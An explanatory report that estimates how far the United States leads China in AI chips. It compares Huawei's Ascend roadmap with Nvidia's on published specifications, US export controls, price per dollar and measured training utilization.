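# How far the United States leads China in AI chips: Huawei's Ascend line, domestic-chip targets and mature-node capacity

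## What an estimate of the lead has to measure

The United States and China compete to supply the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest supplier. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, sells the leading Chinese line, Ascend. Since 2020 the US government has restricted what China can buy and what it can manufacture, and much of the argument over those restrictions depends on how far ahead the United States is. Published estimates of the lead range from almost nothing to a factor of a hundred.

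On the BG2 podcast in September 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mocked the idea that China was two or three years behind. "They're nanoseconds behind us," he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of computing power for AI, estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year.

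Huang made the remark while arguing for letting Nvidia sell in China, not to measure the lead, and he combined chip design, manufacturing and the drive of Chinese engineers. Nvidia also has a financial interest in such sales, as ABC News noted in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), when Huang made much the same case to Congress in December 2026. The remark may be fair as a warning about how fast Chinese firms learn, but nobody can check it because he named no chip and no date.

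### Four meanings of "the lead"

Even careful analysts can disagree, because "the lead" can mean any of four quantities:

- Years between comparable chips. Take a Chinese chip, find the date when a US firm first shipped one as good, and subtract. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. That is a lead of four years.
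- The ratio of performance per chip. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations from December 2025, found the best US chips about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones, and expected seventeen times by the second half of 2027.
- The ratio of total output, meaning the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Epoch AI's figure of less than 4% belongs here, and amounts to a ratio of roughly 25 to 1.
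- Months between AI models, from the date when a US model reached some level of ability to the date when a Chinese model matched it.

The performance ratio between two companies' best chips can grow even when the lead in years stays the same. Suppose Huawei always runs four years behind Nvidia. If Nvidia's best chip improves by 50% each year, the ratio is 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5. If Nvidia's best chip doubles each year, the ratio is 2 to the fourth power, or 16. This is why Epoch AI can forecast both a steady lag of three to four years until at least 2030 and a per-chip gap that widens to about 17.5 times by 2027.

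The gap between models is the least closely related to the other three. Chinese developers use Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented as well as Chinese ones, and better training methods can make up for some missing hardware. McGuire holds that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, and trails only in computing power. That view is generous to China, but if it is even roughly right, Chinese models can be months behind American ones while Chinese chips are years behind.

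### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Running the model mostly means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the products. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does a huge number of these multiplications at once.

AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the model processes vast amounts of data, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links between chips leave fast chips idle. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

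Inference has two stages, which strain a chip differently. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt together. It uses each weight it fetches from memory on many tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so the limit is usually how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. For each token it has to read the weights again, along with its stored working on the text so far, so the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move to and from memory each second.

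Suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4 terabytes per second (TB/s). The chip can read through the weights 40 times a second, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Serving many users together raises total output, because one pass through the weights then yields a token for each of them. Still, a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory can do well at prefill and badly at decode, and a single performance figure will not show the difference.

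### Dies, memory and process nodes

The word "chip" can mean a die, which is one piece of cut silicon, or the finished package that goes into a server. An AI chip package usually holds one or more compute dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is a pile of memory dies. The stacks sit beside the compute dies on a shared base, the interposer, whose thousands of tiny wires carry data between them. Manufacturers cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so they put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large compute dies with eight stacks of HBM.

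Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two compute dies, so an estimate that counts dies gives twice the number of chips, even if every die ends up in a working product. A factory with plenty of compute dies but too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or packaging capacity will turn out few finished accelerators.

The number of arithmetic circuits that fit on a die depends largely on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser transistors. But the names no longer match any physical dimension, and one company's "5 nm" may differ from another's, so transistors per square millimetre are a safer comparison.

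Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and finer patterns call for shorter wavelengths. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, use a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm for their finest work. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so chipmakers there rely on DUV. They can still print fine patterns by multipatterning, which means building up one layer of the circuit in several passes. Each extra pass adds time and expense, and a slight misalignment between passes can ruin the chip. Advanced chips made with DUV therefore cost more to produce, and fewer of them work.

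Most industry counts treat 28 nm and older as mature nodes. Factories at these nodes make the controllers, sensors and power chips that go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. The compute dies of leading AI accelerators are made at advanced nodes, 7 nm and below, so a country can have a great deal of mature capacity and still be short of AI chips.

Six companies recur in the estimates:

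- Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and owns no factories.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's compute dies and runs the world's most advanced foundry business, making chips to other companies' designs.
- Huawei designs the Ascend chips and builds them into complete systems.
- SMIC is China's leading foundry and Huawei's main manufacturing partner.
- CXMT is China's largest maker of memory and has begun to produce HBM.
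- Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, competes with Huawei for customers and for CXMT's HBM.

### TPP and the H100-equivalent

To add up different chips, analysts need a common unit. The usual one comes from US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), defined total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau, or BIS, is the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. Its formula is:

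TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. By convention, datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS), multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The common formats are FP16 (16 bits), FP8 (8 bits) and FP4 (4 bits). Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels the gain in speed.

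Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, runs at 1,979 TFLOPS in FP8:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800

The same chip runs about half as fast in FP16, and the result is the same. Nvidia also advertises 3,958 TFLOPS for the H100 in FP8, but that speed applies only to "sparse" calculations, where the chip skips zeros that occur in a set pattern. BIS counts only the ordinary "dense" figure. Anyone who compares one chip's sparse speed with another's dense speed will be wrong by a factor of two.

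An H100-equivalent expresses computing power as a multiple of one H100:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (TPP of the chip ÷ TPP of the H100)

Huawei's Ascend 950 delivers 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. By that measure, each chip counts as about half an H100.

The choice of number format can still change the result. BIS uses the highest TPP that a chip reaches in any format. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, for a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 H100-equivalents. But the H100 has no FP4 mode, and the B300 reaches that TPP only on work that tolerates 4-bit numbers, so its advantage is smaller on jobs that need FP8 or FP16.

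A larger weakness is that TPP measures only peak arithmetic, leaving out memory, the links between chips and software. Epoch AI, which uses H100-equivalents for its output estimates, thinks the measure probably overstates Huawei's performance, because CANN, the software layer through which programs use Ascend chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. However, Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth than on TPP. The unit works well for adding up a national supply but poorly for predicting how fast a given model will run.

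### US controls from 2020 to 2024

Four sets of US rules strongly shaped China's position in 2026. They restricted its access first to foreign foundries, then to chips and equipment, and finally to memory.

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020. The Commerce Department had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so companies needed a licence to export US goods to it, but Huawei could still design its own chips and order them from foreign foundries. In May 2020 the department extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with certain US equipment, as it announced in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. Foundries everywhere relied on such equipment, so Huawei could no longer avoid the restrictions by using a factory outside the United States. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on Huawei*,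 named TSMC as an example of the foundries the rule targeted. Chips already in production on 15 May could go to Huawei if they shipped before 14 September 2020, according to WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again* (2020). McGuire reports that TSMC still made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei illicitly in 2023 and 2024.

On 7 October 2022 the United States widened its controls from one company to the whole country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and certain items for Chinese supercomputers. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that preceded TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. These thresholds covered Nvidia's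 A100, released in 2020, and all more powerful chips.

The same package went after China's ability to make such chips itself. A Bureau of Industry and Security press release set out which Chinese factories would need licences for US items:

- factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, with the three-dimensional transistors of those nodes;
- factories making DRAM, the type of memory that goes into HBM, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
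- factories making NAND flash storage with 128 layers or more.

BIS would presumptively deny licenses for Chinese-owned factories and decide those for multinationals' factories case by case. It also limited the help Americans could give to advanced chipmaking in China.

The chip rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and link speed, so Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 in China by slowing their links without reducing their arithmetic performance. In October 2023 BIS acknowledged that chips outside the rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to trigger the control.

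BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the compute dies in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced each banned chip with several small ones. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 faces the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more, which at that TPP means a die area of about 270 square millimetres or less. Exporters could send a middle tier of weaker data-centre chips to China if they notified BIS in advance and BIS did not object.

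The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to stop chips reaching China through intermediaries. It also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Chinese firms could still rent time on US chips in foreign data centres. BIS only asked for comments on that problem, and the US did not broadly restrict such rentals until November 2026, as Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) describe in *Jensen Huang is back*.

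Rules that took effect on 2 December 2024 extended US export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. All the HBM then in production exceeded that threshold. Another Bureau press release listed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 names to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers and chip factories. Before the rules, a Chinese designer with enough compute dies could buy the memory to go with them from South Korea. Afterwards it had to draw on stockpiles, smuggle HBM in, or wait for Chinese suppliers to learn to make it.

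## Comparing the chips on their published specifications

Every estimate of the lead relies at least partly on datasheets or roadmaps. The table lists Huawei's Ascend line alongside the Nvidia chips that analysts most often compare it with. Speeds are peak rates for dense arithmetic in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations per second. TPP is each chip's highest value, as in the BIS rule. A dash marks a format that the chip lacks or that isn't used in the comparisons here.

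| Chip | First shipment | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 2023 | 0.4 | – | – | 6,400 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | 0.8 | – | – | 12,800 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | – | 1 | 2 | 8,000 | 112 | 1.4 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 (planned) | – | 1 | 2 | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 (planned) | – | 2 | 4 | 16,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
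| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 (planned) | – | 2 | 8 | 32,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | – | 3.6 | 14 | 56,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | – | – | 5,000 | 80 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 0.15 | 0.30 | – | 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 36,000 | 180 | 8.0 |
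| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | H2 2026 (planned) | – | 17.5 | 35 | 140,000 | 288 | 22 |

The table's speed and bandwidth figures for the 910B are estimates, set at half those of the 910C because the 910C combines two 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Nvidia quotes two FP4 speeds for Rubin, 50 PFLOPS for inference and 35 for training. The table uses the lower one, which fits the ratios that Epoch AI publishes.

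Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance to get under the US limits but left it with fast memory. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power but only 20% more memory bandwidth.

### The two companies' roadmaps

In his keynote at the Huawei Connect conference in September 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei executive Eric Xu said the company would release a new generation of Ascend chips every year and double computing power each time. The 950PR would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026, the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028.

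The two 950 chips use the same compute die but different memory. PR stands for prefill and recommendation, where recommendation means choosing what a shopping or video app shows next. Neither job needs much memory bandwidth, so Huawei gave the 950PR a cheap memory of its own design, HiBL 1.0. DT stands for decode and training. The 950DT uses a faster Huawei memory, HiZQ 2.0, with two and a half times the planned bandwidth of the 950PR.

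Huawei's new 950 scores 8,000 on TPP, the export-control measure, down from 12,800 for the 910C, because Huawei switched to smaller compute dies, probably for manufacturing reasons. McGuire emphasized this decline. But the 910C cannot do FP8 or FP4 arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* points out that it supports the same older formats as the original Ascend 910 of 2019, which are adequate for training but inefficient for modern inference. A model that runs well in FP4 gets 2 PFLOPS from a 950 but only 0.8 PFLOPS from a 910C, where it would have to use FP16, so the 950 is up to two and a half times faster for some customers.

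Nvidia's line has improved much faster. Between the A100 in 2020 and the B300 in 2025, TPP rose almost elevenfold. Part of that increase came from adding number formats with fewer bits. In FP16, which all these chips can run, the increase was about sevenfold. In March 2025 Huang presented a roadmap with Rubin in 2026, a larger version called Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. On paper, Rubin has 2.6 times the TPP of the B300 and nearly three times the memory bandwidth.

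### One pair of chips, several ratios

The B300 and the 950DT are the closest thing to a like-for-like pair at the end of 2026. Each is its maker's answer for decode and training. Dividing the B300's figures by the 950DT's gives:

- FP4 arithmetic: 13.5 ÷ 2 = 6.75
- FP8 arithmetic: 4.5 ÷ 1 = 4.5
- memory bandwidth: 8 ÷ 4 = 2
- memory capacity: 288 ÷ 144 = 2

So the same two chips can be used to argue that Nvidia is nearly seven times ahead or that it is twice as good. Epoch AI leads with the higher ratio, 6.75, which is right for prefill with a model that tolerates 4-bit numbers but too high for nearly everything else.

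The FP4 and FP8 ratios differ because of the B300's design. Going from FP8 to FP4 doubles the speed of the 950DT and of Nvidia's B200, but triples that of the B300. Nvidia gave the B300 more FP4 performance and memory than the B200 but the same FP8 performance, so a lab training in FP8 gets no extra arithmetic speed by choosing the B300 over the B200.

The comparison with the H100 is more mixed. The 950DT has about half the H100's FP8 throughput, but about a fifth more memory bandwidth and 144 GB of memory against 80 GB. For a model with 70 GB of weights, which fits on either chip, dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the weights gives a single user at most 48 tokens a second in decode on an H100, 57 on a 950DT and 114 on a B300. In prefill, the H100 would process the same user's prompt about twice as fast as the 950DT. These figures are upper limits, and real software stays below them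 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

Epoch AI compares the 950PR to a different Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a card with 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth from ordinary graphics memory. Huawei had planned to match both figures exactly. But Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which is built around the 950PR, has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Chinese press coverage cited by TrendForce. Both are an eighth below the roadmap figures of 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s.

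The B300 has almost six times the bandwidth of the 950PR, mostly because Huawei designed the 950PR as a cheap chip for a job that needs little bandwidth.

### What a dollar buys

Huawei's chips are also cheaper. Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300:

- FP4 arithmetic: 0.34 TFLOPS per dollar for the B300, 0.10 for the 950DT
- memory bandwidth: 0.2 GB/s per dollar for both

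On these assumptions, Nvidia's advantage in computing speed shrinks from 6.75 times to 3.4 times, and its advantage in bandwidth disappears. A company that mainly runs trained models for many users could, on paper, do as well with Huawei's chips.

The result depends heavily on Epoch AI's guess that the 950DT costs $20,000. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the guess was right before the increase, the chip now costs $32,000. With the B300 still at $40,000, Nvidia's advantage per dollar then rises to 5.4 times in FP4 arithmetic and 1.6 times in bandwidth. If the guess was too low or too high, both numbers change in proportion.

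Price comparisons are also less useful within China, because Nvidia cannot sell a B300 directly to a customer there and buyers rarely get to choose between it and Huawei's 950DT. A high price for the 950DT may simply mean that Huawei's customers have few alternatives. Performance per dollar is a better guide to how the two companies would compete in a third country, such as Malaysia or Egypt, where Huawei has been looking for business.

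### How analysts count the years

The estimated lag in years depends on the measure used to match the chips. Epoch AI's four-year lag for the Ascend 970 is based on FP4 performance. Under the 2025 roadmap, the chip would deliver 8 PFLOPS, close to the B200's 9.

The method is harder to apply to the 950DT. Epoch AI again estimates a lag of four years, reasoning that the chip has half the arithmetic performance of the H100, but half the performance is not a match. The 950DT's TPP of 8,000 falls between those of the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022), so a strict comparison puts it four to six years behind. Its memory bandwidth is between the H100's and the H200's, which puts it two to four years behind on that measure.

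The older 910C does better. It had 81% of the H100's TPP and 96% of its bandwidth when it entered mass production in early 2025, two to three years after the H100 first shipped. On these figures, Huawei fell further behind between the 910C and the 950DT, partly because TSMC made many of the 910C's compute dies.

Such counts have two weaknesses even when the chips match well. Nvidia releases a new chip only every year or two, so a small change in a Chinese specification can change the count by a year or more. The Chinese date is also often a planned one, while the US date is normally when the chip actually shipped. McGuire allowed for this by assuming that the Ascend 960, due in the fourth quarter of 2027, would not be widely available until 2028.

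The number of years since Nvidia could first make such a chip also doesn't show how long Huawei will need to make a B300, because Huawei has to do so without the manufacturing equipment that Nvidia's suppliers used.

### The forecasts of a seventeenfold gap

McGuire's forecast that the gap will grow from five times to seventeen times is based on Huawei's and Nvidia's own plans. For each year from 2023 to 2029, McGuire compares the best chip each company sold, or planned to sell, in the first half of the year. The Huawei figures come from the September 2025 roadmap. The Nvidia figures come from Huang's March 2025 roadmap, with additions from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

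The starting figure can be checked. Huawei's best chip by TPP in December 2025 was the 910C, at 12,800:

54,000 ÷ 12,800 = 4.2

Nvidia rates the B300 slightly higher in its GB300 racks, at 15 PFLOPS in FP4, which gives a ratio of 4.7. "About five" is therefore fair, though slightly rounded up.

McGuire adds that TPP leaves out the benefit of FP8 and FP4, so a fuller comparison would favour the United States even more. This seems mistaken, because the fivefold gap already includes Nvidia's strength in 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 reaches a TPP of 54,000 only in FP4. In FP8 its TPP is 36,000, or 2.8 times that of the 910C.

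The seventeenfold figure most plausibly comes from comparing Rubin Ultra with the Ascend 960. Seventeen times the 960's planned TPP of 16,000 is 272,000, or 68 PFLOPS in FP4. That is about what Rubin Ultra would deliver if Nvidia doubled Rubin's computing power, as analysts then expected.

Two divisions give exactly the 17.5 times that Epoch AI forecast for 2027:

- Rubin against the Ascend 950: 35 ÷ 2 = 17.5
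- a doubled Rubin Ultra against the Ascend 960: 70 ÷ 4 = 17.5

The near-agreement between the two forecasts is weak confirmation because both rely on much the same pair of company roadmaps. Both also depended on Nvidia keeping its schedule and on Huawei's first 960 not arriving until the end of 2027.

### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed and will not arrive until 2028. The chip may also be less impressive than Nvidia first suggested. Epoch AI now expects its FP4 performance to be between one and two times Rubin's, with a median estimate of 38 PFLOPS, compared with 35 for Rubin. Early reports gave Rubin Ultra a terabyte of memory, but Nvidia has reportedly considered versions with as little as 192 GB because memory has become scarce and expensive.

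At Huawei Connect on 17 September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said the company would split the Ascend 960 into two chips and launch them in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT, the version for decode and training, is due three quarters earlier than the old roadmap had scheduled the 960.

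ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian report based on coverage in The Register, lists the new specifications. The 960DT keeps the figures Huawei had planned for the 960: 2 PFLOPS in FP8, 4 PFLOPS in FP4, and 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s. The 960PR has the same FP8 speed but much slower memory, at 2.4 TB/s. It reaches 8 PFLOPS in FP4, which Shilov (2026) notes in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* is twice what the 2025 roadmap had led people to expect.

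Huawei has revised the 970's FP4 speed up from 8 to 14 PFLOPS and its FP8 speed down from 4 to 3.6 PFLOPS. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, has 28 PFLOPS in FP4 and 38.4 TB/s of bandwidth. Like Nvidia with the B300, Huawei seems to be putting extra circuits into 4-bit arithmetic and letting speed in wider formats grow slowly.

With Rubin Ultra delayed, Rubin is the Nvidia chip to beat in 2027. Dividing Rubin's figures by Huawei's gives these ratios:

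| Huawei chip | Planned launch | FP4 | FP8 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 9.2 |

Under the new plans, the gap is 17.5 times only until the 960DT appears, and about nine times for most of 2027. If Rubin Ultra had arrived on time with double Rubin's performance, the ratio against the 960DT would still have been 17.5 at the end of the year. McGuire had already assumed that Huawei would have a 960 by late 2027, so the fall in his figure for that period is due to Nvidia's delay. Huawei's earlier launch mainly improves its position in the first three quarters of the year.

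The 960PR lowers the ratio to 4.4 in FP4. Its TPP under the BIS definition is 32,000, the highest of any Huawei chip due in 2027. By the measure McGuire used, the gap would then be slightly smaller at the end of 2027 than in December 2025, contrary to the forecast. But that measure overstates the performance of a specialised chip. The 960PR is no faster than the 960DT in FP8, and Rubin has nine times its memory bandwidth. For a chip that has to handle training as well as inference, a ratio of about nine is the better estimate.

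Nvidia's figures are also somewhat uncertain. If Rubin delivers the 50 PFLOPS that Nvidia advertises for inference, the ratio of its FP4 performance to Huawei's becomes 12.5 for the 960DT and 6.3 for the 960PR.

The new dates also shorten the lag in years, by an amount that depends on the measure. McGuire had expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 before the end of 2027. The 960DT should do so in the first quarter of that year, roughly three years after the H200 came out, with about 1% more TPP and twice the bandwidth. But the H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 of 2022, so on arithmetic alone the 960DT is still four to five years behind. The 960PR comes as close to the B200 in FP4 as the old 970 would have, but more than a year sooner and less than three years after the B200. In 2028 the revised 970 should pass the B300 in FP4, about three years after that chip shipped,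 although it will not match even the B200 in FP8.

Epoch AI forecast that in 2028 Nvidia's Rubin Ultra would have 9 to 18 times the FP4 performance of the original version of Huawei's 960. The range is about 4 to 9 times against the 960PR, and would be 2.5 to 5 times against the 970 if Huawei ships that chip in time for the 2028 comparison. Nvidia also plans to launch Feynman in 2028 but has published no comparable figures for it, so the gap could narrow and then widen again within months.

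### How far to trust the new roadmap

All of this assumes that Huawei delivers what it announced. Its record is short but reasonable. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, on schedule, though with less memory than planned. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautioned that some of the numbers still need a datasheet to support them. The 960DT's memory is the most demanding specification. Huawei has to raise bandwidth from 4 TB/s on the 950DT to 9.6 TB/s a quarter later, using memory that it designs itself and has disclosed little about producing.

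A launch date is also a poor guide to what Chinese data centres will be running. According to The Straits Times, the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei already cannot make enough chips to meet demand. If Huawei launches the 960DT in small numbers in the first quarter of 2027, the 950DT will for some time remain the best Huawei chip that most customers can get, and for them the gap to Rubin will still be 17.5 times.

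## Checking performance in real use

A chip reaches its datasheet speed only while its arithmetic circuits are busy, and in real work they are idle much of the time. They wait for data from memory or other chips, and between kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. In a run that lasts weeks, some chips fail, and the others stop until the job restarts.

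For training, engineers sum up these losses as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), where FLOPs are arithmetic operations:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, a weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Only active parameters, those used for a given token, count. Many recent models are mixtures of experts (MoE), which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of these groups for each token.

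Suppose 1,000 H100s train a model with 20 billion active parameters at 3 million tokens per second, using 16-bit numbers:

- work done: 6 × 20 billion × 3 million = 360 PFLOPS
- peak: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 PFLOPS
- MFU: 360 ÷ 990 = 36%

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak computing speed that training actually uses, so a chip with a lower MFU can still be faster if its peak is high enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an MFU of 21% for training on Nvidia's B300, or 18% after counting the time lost to restarts. At 21% of its 16-bit peak, a B300 delivers about 470 TFLOPS, which is more than the estimated peak of an Ascend 910B.

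### Where an Ascend chip loses time

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of the Ascend 910C's performance in training. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used the chips to further train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Utilization was only 11.67% with the open-source software recipe.

Communication between chips took up 52% of the time. Most of that time went to combining partial results and passing data between groups of chips that held different layers of the model. Sending tokens to the right experts, often a bottleneck in mixture-of-experts models, accounted for only 14.5% of communication, which the team credits to Huawei's fast links.

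Memory access was the next problem. The chips' matrix units stayed busy during large multiplications, but DeepSeek-V4 also uses sparse attention, which saves work by looking at only selected parts of the earlier text. One training step for sparse attention took 17% of all computing time, more than any other operation, although the arithmetic unit it relied on was active for less than 10% of that time. The chip was mostly fetching scattered pieces of data and calculating their locations.

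The software also split the work too finely. A single training step launched 206,503 kernels, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds. Conversions between number formats accounted for about 40,000 launches.

The team divided the model differently among the chips, merged small kernels and had an AI agent rewrite some of the slowest kernels. On the same hardware, utilization rose to 34.22%, nearly three times the starting figure. A measured performance ratio between two chips can therefore change a great deal with the software, and it goes out of date quickly.

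### The 60% figure

The best-known measurement of an Ascend chip is that the 910C reaches 60% of the H100's performance. It traces back to an early 2025 post on X by Yuchen Jin, though most reports credit it to tests by DeepSeek. Jin wrote that inference on the 910C achieved 60% of the H100's performance "from developers experience", and that hand-written kernels gave a higher result. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* quoted the post and described Jin as an AI industry figure, but did not mention a job at DeepSeek.

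The claim that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of the Nvidia H100's inference performance changed as it spread. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference performance* credited the result to DeepSeek researchers and referred to "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin". TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei's Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100's Inference Power* named the Chinese outlet AGI Hunt as the source of such reports. Jin had said that tuning could push performance above 60%, but The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* reported "up to 60 percent". By April 2025 TrendForce was citing reports of 60–70%, alongside a 16-bit speed of 320 TFLOPS for the 910C, which would be only a third of the H100's.

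DeepSeek may have run its own tests, but none of these reports gives the model, number format or number of simultaneous users, any of which could change the ratio. On paper, the 910C has 96% of the H100's memory bandwidth and 81% of its 16-bit speed. If the H100 runs in FP8 while the 910C stays in FP16, the 910C has 40% of the H100's arithmetic speed. A result of 60% is therefore plausible for inference in early 2025, but it is closer to a developer's rough estimate than to a benchmark result.

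The 60% figure also does not cover training. Jin called long-term training reliability a critical weakness of Chinese chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article that attributed the figure to DeepSeek.

### Huawei's comparison with the H20

When Huawei launched the Atlas 350 card in March 2026, it said that the card was 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* attributes a rounded version, 2.8 times, to Zhang Dixuan, the head of Huawei's Ascend computing business. The card delivers 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, so the claim implies a speed for the H20:

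1.56 ÷ 2.87 = 0.54 PFLOPS

Huawei claims that its Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator with 1.56 PFLOPS of FP4 compute* called the claim impossible to verify because the H20 has no FP4 mode. The H20's datasheet lists 0.15 PFLOPS in FP16 and 0.30 in FP8. Dividing the Atlas 350's FP4 speed by the H20's FP8 speed gives 5.3, which is higher than Huawei's figure. The 2.87 may come from a test on a particular task, but nobody can repeat the test without knowing the task.

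The Atlas 350 card is also slower than the chip Huawei had announced. The roadmap listed the 950PR at 2 PFLOPS in FP4, and the card falls 22% short of that. Its TPP is 6,240, or about 0.4 H100-equivalents, instead of 8,000.

In decode, the H20 has the advantage instead, because its memory delivers 4 TB/s against the Atlas 350's 1.4 TB/s. If the model's weights took up the same space on both chips, the H20 could produce tokens for a single user almost three times as fast. Using FP4 weights on the Atlas 350 and FP8 weights on the H20 would reduce that advantage to about 1.4 times, because FP4 weights take half the space. When generating images and other media, the Atlas 350 is at most 60% faster than the H20, according to Chinese coverage cited by TrendForce, and it draws 50% more power.

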